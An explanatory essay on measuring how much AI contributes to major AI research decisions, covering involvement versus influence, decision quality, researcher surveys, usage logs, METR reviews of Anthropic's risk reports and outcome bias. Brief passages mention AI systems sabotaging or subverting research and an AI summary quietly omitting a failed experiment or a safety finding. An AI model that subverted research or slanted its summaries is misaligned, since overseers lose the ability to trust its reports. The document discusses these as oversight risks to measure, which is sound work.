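# AI Involvement in Research Decisions, Decision Quality, and Whether AI Is Speeding Up AI Research

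## AI research decisions and the question of acceleration

AI research automation is the use of AI to do parts of AI research and development, such as writing code and choosing experiments. AI companies and outside researchers try to measure how far it has gone, largely to learn whether it will change how fast AI improves. One proposed measure is to have researchers at a company report how much AI contributed to its most important decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run (the long computation that produces a new model).

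Suppose a company reports that AI contributed to 90% of its major research decisions last year. AI may well be speeding up AI research there, but the figure doesn't establish that. A reader would also need to know whether the decisions were any better than the ones people would have made alone.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that step. Three companies each used to run 100 experiments a year, 10 of which yielded a usable improvement. All three now report the same 90% AI involvement in research decisions. At the first, AI mostly drafts memos and the researchers pick the experiments they would have picked anyway, so the company still gets 10 improvements a year. At the second, AI catches weak proposals early, and the company gets 15 improvements from 100 experiments. At the third, AI produces proposals faster than people did, but the proposals are worse. That company runs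 150 experiments, of which only 6% yield an improvement, so it ends the year with 9 improvements, one fewer than before.

Even the second company's higher hit rate may be only partly due to AI's advice. If the company also bought many more chips that year, some of the improvement may have come from testing its ideas more thoroughly.

### What AI research consists of

Economists who study automation usually start from a list of the tasks in a job. In the United States they use O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations, but its entries are far too broad for studying the automation of AI research. For the occupation closest to AI researcher, the first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, made a finer list in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks the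 work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks under six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

A team might think that a new way of filtering web text will make models better at mathematics. In the decide phase, its members choose whether to work on this, what to drop for it, and how much computing power to request. In the design phase, they specify which model sizes to train, what to compare them with, and what result would count as success. The build phase covers the code and the datasets. The run phase covers launching and watching the training jobs, and keeping the hardware working and the company's public services up. In the analyze phase, the team works out whether a small gain on a mathematics test is real or noise. In the communicate phase, it writes up the finding and recommends the filter for the company's next flagship model. Someone more senior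 then has to decide whether to use it, which starts the cycle again with far more money at stake.

Every phase involves decisions. Most are small, such as which of two cheap experiments to run first or whether to restart a crashed job. A few are high-stakes research decisions, which commit large resources or carry large risks, such as launching a training run, dividing compute between teams or deploying a model. Both kinds require research judgment, the skill of choosing which questions, ideas and experiments to pursue and of interpreting their results. Researchers often call it "taste". Epoch AI divided the tasks that require this judgment more finely than other tasks because people disagree about it. One of its examples is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the further training that follows a model's first long run.

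Epoch AI also rated how much current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI acknowledges that these ratings are subjective. Like the 90% figure, the upper steps of the scale describe who does the work without setting any standard for the quality of the result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applied the six phases to the output of the company's coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step programming work, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Both statements are consistent with a 90% involvement figure. A planning memo is short compared with the code that follows from it, so an AI system that supplied two paragraphs of analysis for every major decision would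 barely register in a count of words.

### Involvement, influence, quality, uplift and acceleration

Much of the confusion comes from using one word, usually "contribution" or "automation", for several different things.

*AI involvement* is how much an AI system contributed to a decision, whether or not the contribution was any good. For example, an AI system might summarise forty experiment logs for a team choosing its next training recipe. *AI influence* is the narrower case where the decision would have been different without the AI, such as when the team drops its chosen recipe because the AI system found test questions in the recipe's training data. The 90% in the opening case measures involvement, and could include a great deal of influence or almost none.

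*Decision quality* is how good a choice was compared with the other options, given what the people choosing could have known at the time. A team that backs the recipe with the best record in careful small-scale tests has made a good decision, even if the large run then performs poorly. An AI system can have a lot of influence and still lower decision quality, for example by talking a team out of its best idea.

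*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI increases researchers' output, expressed as an equivalent increase in working speed. A researcher who uses AI to finish three weeks' work in one has an uplift of three. *Acceleration* is an increase in the overall pace of AI progress compared with an earlier period. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index (a single score combining many benchmarks) and now gain 20, its pace has doubled.

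Uplift doesn't produce an equal amount of acceleration. A researcher who writes experiments three times faster still has to wait for chips to run them on, so when compute also limits progress, acceleration is smaller than uplift. OpenAI reports that its own counts of code and experiments are rising, but says that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, points out that further progress may simply require more automation. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company could automate more every year just to keep its pace steady.

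### Fourteen metrics, and what each one bears on

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed surveying researchers about AI's part in high-stakes decisions. They saw two gaps in the existing data: benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and neglect tasks like choosing research ideas, and hardly anyone had data on the consequences of automation, as opposed to its extent. They wanted to know, for instance, whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

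Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Metrics 1 to 5 come from experiments on AI systems, 6 and 7 from staff surveys, 8 to 10 from monitoring day-to-day work, and 11 to 14 from records of how a company organises and spends. They also sort the metrics by whether they bear on the extent of automation, AI progress, or oversight, which they define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They divide oversight into oversight capacity (the ability to oversee), achieved oversight (how much takes place) and oversight demand (how much the process needs). They call the difference between oversight demand and achieved oversight the oversight gap.

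| Metric | Extent of automation | AI progress | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on AI research tasks | Yes | Yes | |
| 2. Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Yes | Yes | Demand |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | | | Capacity |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | | | Demand |
| 5. Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Yes | Yes | |
| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Yes | Yes | Capacity |
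| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | Yes | | Achieved, demand |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Yes | | Achieved |
| 9. Defects in AI-generated work | | | Achieved, demand |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | | | Demand |
| 11. Researcher headcount and spread of performance | Yes | Yes | Capacity, achieved |
| 12. How compute divides between activities | Yes | | |
| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | Yes | | |
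| 14. Lists of actions AI has permission to take | Yes | | Demand |

The decision survey, metric 7, has no entry in the column for AI progress. Chan and colleagues offer it as a sign of how far automation has gone and how much oversight the process needs, since a failure does more damage when it affects a major decision. They never offer it as a measure of speed, which is how the reader in the opening case used it.

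They also state the limitation under the heading "Does not capture decision quality". If decisions are poor where AI involvement is high, they write, automation could be less extensive than the metric suggests, or less likely to increase AI progress. The second possibility is the problem of the three companies above. By the first, they presumably mean that AI hasn't really taken over a piece of work if people must keep repairing the results.

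Of the five metrics that do bear on progress, only metric 5 tracks it directly. If reaching a given benchmark score takes half as much compute this year as last, efficiency has doubled. But metric 5 doesn't identify the cause of a gain. Better algorithms, better data and larger training runs can all produce one, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gain may owe nothing to automation. They therefore want companies to read the metrics together, since the decision survey shows that AI was involved but not whether its involvement led to progress.

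The decision figure can also mislead in the other direction. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated nearly all of its research except one activity, such as setting the high-level direction. Its automation metrics are high, but its pace has hardly changed. When AI takes over that last activity, the pace jumps while the metrics barely move. On a decision survey, that might appear as a rise from 90% to 95%, which few readers would find notable.

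Theorists also disagree about what fully automating AI research would do. Chan and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson, who explore how software improvements alone could make further improvements come faster and faster, and Erdil and Barnett, who argue that automating AI research would probably not accelerate progress by itself. Even an accurate measurement of AI involvement doesn't settle that dispute.

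### Forecasts, safety thresholds and reporting rules

Many AI forecasters extend a trend line. Epoch AI complains that they choose whatever is easiest to measure, although they care about how close AI has come to doing AI research. The results vary enormously with the measure. In early November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, AI could be less than a year from fully improving itself. Twelve days later Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's and Google's records of real research tasks to argue that the popular forecasts greatly overstate AI's progress. The benchmark-based estimate of the length of task that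 AI can complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

When asked directly, forecasters have also distinguished automation from acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which they estimated the chance that AI would soon triple the pace of progress, fitting six years' worth at the 2018–2024 rate into two. Their estimate rose to only 18% when they assumed AI systems that outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The report dates from February 2026, before METR's estimate, and the same forecasters might well give a higher estimate now.

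Company safety thresholds matter more immediately, because crossing one can oblige a company to act. OpenAI defines its threshold by uplift, while Anthropic defines its by acceleration. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement is a model whose impact equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the July 2026 version of Anthropic's threshold has two conditions. The first is that overall progress runs, or looks set to run, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that AI, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it may meet this threshold imminently. A figure for AI involvement in research decisions is relevant to the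 second condition at most, and is only weak evidence for it.

An Anthropic risk report drew on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May 2026 and judged that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR then examined Anthropic's next risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

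Legislation is at an earlier stage. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommended that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research, though it found only limited evidence on whether current partial automation was accelerating AI capabilities. OpenAI has said that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI.

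Chan and colleagues list the decision survey as a promising candidate for confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as an industry-wide average. They also suggest reading it alongside metric 9, the defect rate in AI-generated work. If both measures rose together, officials would have good reason to worry about oversight, whether or not research had sped up.

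## Recording how much AI contributed to a decision

Chan and colleagues outline what a decision survey should ask and when. Each company still has to define which decisions count and how to assess AI's part in them. Chan and colleagues expect this to be harder than collecting the answers.

### Which decisions to list, and when to ask

High-stakes research decisions include those about training runs, compute, deployment and research priorities. To list them consistently, a company needs a clear cut-off, such as every training run above a certain cost. Otherwise, the share of decisions that involved AI is easy to inflate. Suppose a company lists 20 major decisions in a year, and AI had a part in 18 of them, or 90%. If the company adds 80 routine decisions about restarting crashed jobs, and AI helped with every one, the share rises to 98% even though the major decisions are the same.

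A simple count also gives every decision the same weight. The two decisions without AI could be the year's largest training run and the release of the resulting model, which together might commit more money than the other 18. Readers could see this difference in scale if the company also reported how much compute each decision committed.

Chan and colleagues would let researchers report AI's contribution to a single decision or to a whole category of decisions. Category reports are quicker to collect, but someone who files one report for all training runs has to average over launches with heavy AI use and launches with none. Separate reports also let an auditor compare each one with the memos and analyses behind that decision.

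They suggest that a company could build the survey into existing approvals, such as the sign-off for a training run. People would then answer while they still remember what happened, and there would be a form for every approved decision. But the manager who signs may not know that a junior colleague's analysis came from an AI system, so the people who prepared the proposal should answer too. The company would also need forms for withdrawn and rejected proposals. Otherwise, if an AI system found a flaw in a planned run and the team dropped the plan, the company would have no record of a clear case of AI influence.

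### What the form records

Chan and colleagues propose five forms of AI involvement, and researchers tick every one that applies. Each form is shown here with a hypothetical example and what a tick would imply about AI influence.

| What AI did | Example | Does a tick establish influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed options that people chose from | AI suggests four data mixes for a training run and the team picks one | Only if the team wouldn't have considered that mix |
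| Supplied analysis that informed the decision | AI compares the results of 60 small experiments | Only if the team would have read the results differently |
| Drafted memos or documentation | AI writes up what a meeting agreed | No |
| Made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged | AI recommends giving one team more chips and managers agree | Only if the managers would have divided the chips differently |
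| Flagged a risk or concern that changed the decision | AI finds test questions in the training data and the team delays the launch | Yes, if the answer is accurate |

Researchers then rate how crucial AI was to the decision on a Likert scale, which is a set of ordered answers such as "not at all" to "extremely", and can add comments. The rating is harder to interpret than the boxes because an AI system that saves a team two weeks of analysis may seem crucial even if the team reaches the decision it expected. An AI system may also change a decision with one remark that everyone has forgotten by the sign-off.

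The survey also covers how people oversaw the AI system. An answer like "the team reviewed it" isn't much use, since a review can be a quick glance or a detailed audit. Chan and colleagues note this difference when they discuss tracking defects in AI-generated work, where they would also record how much AI assisted with the review. The decision survey could do the same, because a manager who checks an AI analysis by asking a second AI system has done something different from one who reads the raw results.

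Companies should report the five boxes separately, because AI's share of the work can vary a lot from one stage to the next and a single score would hide this. At a 2025 research conference that required AI authorship, authors rated AI's part in each of four phases of their research, from A (more than 95% human) to D (more than 95% AI). According to an expert comment on the science news site Scimex, less than a third of submissions were rated D for developing the hypothesis, compared with almost half for data analysis and over half for writing.

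### Involvement and influence in the same 20 decisions

AI had a part in 18 of the 20 decisions above. Suppose that in 6 of those, the team would have chosen differently without it. In the other 12, AI summarised results, drafted memos or recommended what the team already favoured. AI involvement is then 90% and AI influence is 30%. A company could truthfully publish either figure as the share of major decisions to which AI "contributed".

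The survey Chan and colleagues outline would produce the 90% but not the 30%. Only the fifth box records whether the decision changed, and it covers only changes prompted by a warning. Researchers would tick the first box whether AI proposed an option the team would never have thought of or listed four obvious ones.

To measure influence, a company therefore needs to add a question such as "What would you have decided without AI?" The answers will be more reliable if the team writes down its preferred option before it sees the AI's analysis. The company can then compare that note with the final decision, although the team might have changed its mind for other reasons, such as new results.

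That method works only when AI gets involved after the team has formed its first preference. If an AI system summarised the experiments and left out a failed one, it had already influenced that preference. The team wouldn't know this and would report that AI changed nothing. The true number of changed decisions could then be higher than 6. It could also be lower if some teams credit AI with ideas that a colleague would have raised the next day.

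### Why involvement matters for oversight

Chan and colleagues offer the survey partly as evidence on oversight. Knowing how much AI was involved in decisions is useful for oversight even when nobody can tell whether the decisions were good, because a company needs to know where AI errors could enter its major decisions and whether anyone would catch them.

If nobody checked the AI's analysis in 5 of the 18 decisions, the company can start requiring checks straight away, without waiting the months it may take to find out whether those decisions were sound.

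AI involvement can matter even when AI has no influence on the decision. For example, an AI system might summarise the safety tests for ten model releases, all of which managers would have approved from the raw results anyway. But if the managers have stopped reading the raw results, a serious omission in the eleventh summary could lead them to release a dangerous model.

The survey can also show whether a company follows its own rules. Chan and colleagues separately propose that companies list which actions AI systems may take and what human approval each one needs. They warn that companies may not follow the list in practice and that approval may be perfunctory. For example, a rule that a person must approve every large training run offers little protection if the forms show that people approve AI recommendations without examining them.

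How much oversight AI needs also depends on the quality of its decisions. Chan and colleagues note that even high-stakes actions might need less oversight if AI systems were much more reliable than people. A company can use high involvement figures to choose which decisions to examine, but it also needs error rates to decide how closely to examine them.

### Usage logs as an alternative

Logs of AI use don't depend on memory or on what people will admit to. In September 2026, OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by research phase, counting it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, technical help and monitoring of training runs notably so, but high-level planning was still minimal.

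Fortune (2026) reported this as planning making up a minimal share of "the work researchers hand off", but a share of text isn't a share of work, let alone of influence. If an agent writes 2 million tokens of code in a month and a 1,000-token memo that leads the team to cancel a large training run, the memo is 0.05% of its output but may be the most consequential thing it wrote that month.

Counting output tokens also leaves out what an agent reads. An agent that works through thousands of pages of logs and reports one anomaly is credited with only a sentence. An agent that fails nine times before it succeeds may produce ten times as much text as one that succeeds on the first try. Token counts also don't show whether anyone read the text, so planning could rise to half of all output because of long strategy documents that nobody opens.

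Usage records can also miss some AI involvement. OpenAI counted the output of coding agents and says its usage metrics capture most but not all of the agents' use. If a research director talks through a compute decision with an ordinary chatbot, that conversation might not appear in the planning category.

Logs are more useful for checking the survey. For each major decision, a company could search the logs from the preceding weeks for AI work on the proposal. If the survey response about a training run reports no AI involvement but the logs contain 40 sessions about that run, someone should correct the response. This check can find unreported AI involvement, but it can't establish whether the sessions changed the decision. OpenAI's November follow-up includes sections on how researchers divide their time and how they see their use of AI, alongside its data on agent usage.

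### Incentives and honest mistakes

Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate AI's part. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) similarly argues that existing norms in academic publishing encourage researchers to hide or minimise what AI contributed. Companies may also have a reason to report low figures, since high ones might lead governments to intervene. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations corroborate the results or run the surveys themselves with standard methods.

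Companies also have incentives to report high figures. Chan and colleagues expect some companies to publish surveys of how AI benefits their staff when the results help with recruitment and marketing. A company that sells AI systems might publish a high involvement figure for the same reasons. So if a company reports 90%, the true figure could be lower.

People can also be wrong without any incentive to mislead. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known evidence, a METR trial in which 16 developers did 246 real tasks on software projects where they had worked for an average of five years. The tasks averaged two hours each, and the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each one. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards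 they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

These developers recorded their own working time, and the trial relied on those records, but they misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. Judging AI's influence on a decision requires a similar comparison, between what the team chose and what it would have chosen without AI. The trial doesn't show how large the error would be for decisions. People may well be better at remembering that a warning changed their plans than at estimating minutes saved.

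The slowdown finding is now out of date because it describes AI tools from February to June 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out zero effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates.

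The comparison is less reliable because the developers who expected the most from AI avoided it. More of them refused to join a study that required doing half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to "no AI". Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made recruitment harder too. Some developers worked on something else while their agents ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes more firmly that newer models speed developers up materially, but it also calls this kind of trial unreliable now.

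Decision surveys may have the same problem. Once a team uses AI from the first discussion of every proposal, its members will have little recent experience of deciding without it, so their answers about what they would have done alone will be closer to guesses.

### Faster work and more valuable work

In a later survey, conducted between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, and the rest included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. For the value of their work, the median estimate was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. One question asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the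 team would need as replacements.

Gains in speed and gains in value differ partly because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quick. METR gives the example of an interactive dashboard that a researcher builds quickly with AI but that matters little to the project. Suppose a researcher spends 39 hours of a 40-hour week on the usual work, at the usual speed, and one hour building a dashboard that would have taken 41 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 80 hours, so the researcher has worked twice as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of the usual work, the week's output is worth just 2.5% more than usual. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models this as a choice of how to divide limited time between tasks. It distinguishes AI's effect on old tasks, on new tasks and on total value, and shows that the gain on new tasks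 can be far greater than the gain in value.

AI involvement in decisions can grow in the same way. If AI makes a detailed analysis almost free, managers may start asking for one before every major decision, including those for which they would never have paid a person to write one. The share of major decisions involving AI would then approach 100%, even though few of the choices changed.

Even the lower value figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could view public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

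METR advises AI companies to define precisely what they are asking about and to ask managers or productivity researchers, not only the people doing the work. Managers may well know better whether a decision changed for most of a project or only for a small part of it. But they may know less than the people doing the work about where the analysis came from, so a decision survey needs answers from both groups.

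### Lessons from Anthropic's staff survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how such a survey can go wrong.

The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could directly replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. People who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 45% had to give the same answer, although a 45% chance would be a poor basis for calling the risk very low.

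The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff learned at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk category, and the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five respondents initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but not those who had given the lowest answer. METR found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

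Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment largely on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

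A company can avoid the same mistakes in a decision survey. METR recommends neutral wording, a larger sample and either a much lower minimum answer or a free choice of percentage. Using percentages would change the result in the 20-decision example. Suppose teams put the chance that AI changed their choice at 90% for four of the 18 decisions involving AI, 30% for eight and zero for six. The chances add up to an expected six changed decisions, or 30% of the 20. If the form had offered only "probably yes" and "probably no", the company would have counted four, or 20%.

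If the company questions people about their answers, it should pick them at random rather than because their answers look inconvenient. It should also report blank forms as blank. If one of the two forms that seemed to show no AI involvement was blank, AI had a part in either 18 or 19 of the 20 decisions, and the company should report a range of 90% to 95%.

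## What makes a research decision good

A company that knows AI changed 6 of its 20 major decisions still has to work out whether the changes were for the better. Decision analysts, who apply probability and logic to practical choices, don't judge this by waiting for the results and counting the successes, because chance can make a sound choice turn out badly or a careless one turn out well.

### Judging a decision before the results arrive

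In a 1968 paper, Ronald Howard defined a decision as an irreversible allocation of resources. The paper appears in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), and Matheson's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026) describes Howard as a founder of decision analysis. Launching a training run fits his definition because the company can't recover the weeks of computing time. *The Art and Science of Making a Good Decision* (Training) quotes Howard's view that a good decision is a logical one, based on the decision-maker's uncertainties, values and preferences. A good outcome is one that people value highly.

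*Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2024) gives the example of a driver who has had too many drinks and gets home without an accident. Driving was still a bad decision, even though it turned out well. The paper lists six requirements for a good decision that people can check when they choose. The flaws in this table are hypothetical.

| Requirement | A flaw in choosing a training run |
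|---|---|
| An appropriate frame | The team debates model size when its real problem is poor data |
| Creative alternatives | An AI system proposes four data mixes that are almost identical |
| Relevant and reliable information | The cost estimate assumes chips that the company no longer uses |
| Clear values and trade-offs | Nobody has settled how much extra cost a gain in safety is worth |
| Sound reasoning | The team treats random variation between two tests as a real gain |
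| Commitment to action | Managers approve the run but reserve no chips for it |

Spetzler and colleagues argue that a decision can be no better than the weakest of its six elements. An AI system that greatly improves the team's information may therefore do little to improve the decision if all the options are poor.

The requirement about values also means that good decisions don't always speed up AI progress. If a company cares a lot about safety, it may be right to spend a tenth of its compute on safety tests that don't raise its score on a capability index.

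Definitions of a good decision differ on how accurate the information has to be. *What's a Good Decision?* (Walls, 2016) requires only that a choice follow logically from the options people considered, what they believed and what they wanted. By that standard, a team that reasons correctly from a badly wrong AI forecast has decided well. *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide from the US National Academies, adds "factual competence", which includes gathering what one needs to make one's beliefs as accurate as possible. Judging AI's contribution requires this stricter standard, because the forecast may be all the AI contributed.

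### The loss from a decision

Decision quality can be expressed as a number, using expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities:

**loss from a decision = expected value of the best available option − expected value of the chosen option**

A loss of zero means that nobody could have chosen better from the options available.

Suppose a team has to choose between two training runs. Run A uses 10 units and has a 60% chance of gaining 30, so its expected net gain is 0.6 × 30 − 10 = 8. Run B uses 4 units and has a 50% chance of gaining 20, so its expected net gain is 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6. A is the better choice, and choosing B means an expected loss of 2 units relative to A.

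Run A still fails 40% of the time, and when it does, the company would have been better off with B, since even a failed run B loses only 4 units instead of 10. Someone who judged by results would condemn the right choice in those cases. If the team chooses B and it succeeds, the company gains 16 units, but the choice was still 2 units worse than A.

A company launches its largest run only once, so the 60% can't describe how often that run succeeds. Howard treated a probability as a measure of what someone knows, and argued that this view had become essential for one-off decisions, such as those in a space programme that depends on a single launch of a hundred-million-dollar rocket.

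Such probabilities can still be wrong, in the sense that the evidence doesn't support them. If the team's small-scale tests justified only a 40% chance of success for run A, the run's expected net gain was 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2. An AI system that reported 60% then led the team to choose a run with an expected net gain 4 units lower than B's, even if run A happened to succeed.

Expected value is also a poor guide when a loss could ruin the company. Howard instead used a gamble's certain equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a person would value as much as the gamble. In his example, a cautious person valued one gamble at $28 and another at $34, although the first had the higher expected value. Similarly, a small company that might not survive losing 10 units could value run A at a guaranteed 2 units and run B at a guaranteed 4. With those figures in the formula, B is the right choice and choosing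 A has a loss of 2.

### Outcome bias

People find it hard to ignore results even when they know they should. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its outcome when that outcome gives no relevant information about the choice. Poker players call this "resulting", according to the National Academies, because even a player who always bets correctly will lose many hands.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested for the bias in five experiments with students. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when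 they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. The two descriptions were otherwise the same. Across all the matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should have affected their ratings. Seven said no, but as a group those seven had still rated the successes higher. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, and all four showed the bias.

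The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. The third experiment made this less plausible by using gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Forty students rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gambled, they gave the decision an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they gave it 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Research teams seldom face that second distortion because they rarely learn what a rejected option would have produced.

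The bias also affected whom people trusted. In the fourth experiment, 29 students predicted physicians' future competence on a scale where 100 meant the most competent in the country. They knew that the physicians hadn't carried out the procedures themselves. Among students who had said that outcomes shouldn't count, good outcomes still raised the predictions slightly, by about 3 points on average.

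In the fifth experiment, each of 111 students saw only one version of events, so they couldn't compare a success with an identical decision that failed. They read about another student who chose between two decks of cards, where a red card would win $20 for the reader and $20 for the other student. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In some versions, the other student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card but not after a red one, since a red card suggested that the unknown deck had plenty of them. The student who lost both draws had therefore decided better than the student who won both. But of the 29 people who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

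Baron and Hershey suspected that an outcome draws attention to the arguments on one side, as a patient's death draws attention to the risks of surgery. In their second experiment, with 41 students, they found that this could explain only part of the effect. The original samples were small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, repeated the first experiment with 692 people online. Unlike in the original, no one rated both versions, and outcomes still affected the ratings.

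A company that reviews its AI-assisted decisions after the results are known is likely to have the same problem. If an AI system recommends run A and the run fails, reviewers may record a bad decision when the company was only unlucky. They may then stop using a system that gave good advice.

Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is still fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. People can also use outcomes to correct their probabilities in a series of similar decisions. If an AI system gives one run a 60% chance of success and the run fails, that is little evidence about the quality of its forecasts. But if it gives 20 unrelated runs a 60% chance each and only 5 succeed, its forecasts are probably too optimistic.

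### Choosing what to compare the decision with

The formula depends on what counts as the best available option. Suppose an AI system recommends run A, and the team would have chosen run B without it. Nobody has suggested a third plan: spend 1 unit on a small test that reliably shows whether run A would work. If the test is positive, which has a 60% chance, the team launches A and nets 30 − 10 − 1 = 19 units. If it is negative, the team launches B and expects to net 6 − 1 = 5. The expected value of testing first is 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 5 = 13.4.

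| What the AI's choice is compared with | Expected net gain | Verdict on choosing run A, worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| What the team would have chosen (run B) | 6 | 2 units better |
| The best option on the table (run A) | 8 | No loss |
| The best option anyone could have found (test first) | 13.4 | 5.4 units worse |

Whether the AI's recommendation improved the decision also depends on who would have made the decision without AI. If an experienced researcher would have thought of the test, the recommendation made the decision 5.4 units worse. If that researcher was on leave and a junior colleague who favoured B would have chosen instead, the same recommendation improved the decision.

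The comparison with what people would have done is the one that matters for acceleration, because people made the decisions behind the company's earlier pace. It is also the hardest to establish, for the same reasons that AI influence is hard to measure.

Comparing a choice with the other listed options is easier, but it can make an AI system look better than it is if the system wrote the list. If the system proposes one mediocre run and three terrible ones, a team that picks the mediocre run has lost nothing by this measure. Spetzler and colleagues call such filler options "decoys" and exclude them from a proper set of alternatives. They also complain that managers often just approve or reject a single proposal, with nothing to compare it to.

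Spetzler and colleagues describe a Canadian oil company whose engineers had a new way to extract bitumen, a heavy form of oil, from deep underground. The engineers kept proposing a project that combined extraction with a refinery on the same remote site, and the company's leaders kept turning it down. When the leaders insisted on a full set of alternatives, the analysis showed that the most valuable plan was to use the new extraction method and pay others to do the refining. Judging the original proposal more carefully would not have revealed this. The example is a favourable one, since Spetzler and colleagues developed the process that the company used, but it shows why companies that want to make better decisions should look beyond the options already proposed.

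That comparison can be unfair if it relies on hindsight, because someone can always think of a better experiment once the results are in. The test in the example counts only if a competent person could have thought of it at the time and had reason to believe it would be reliable.

### Speed and cost

Howard suggested that time may be the hardest resource to get back once it has been allocated. For a company with thousands of reserved chips, a delay can cost more than a small mistake.

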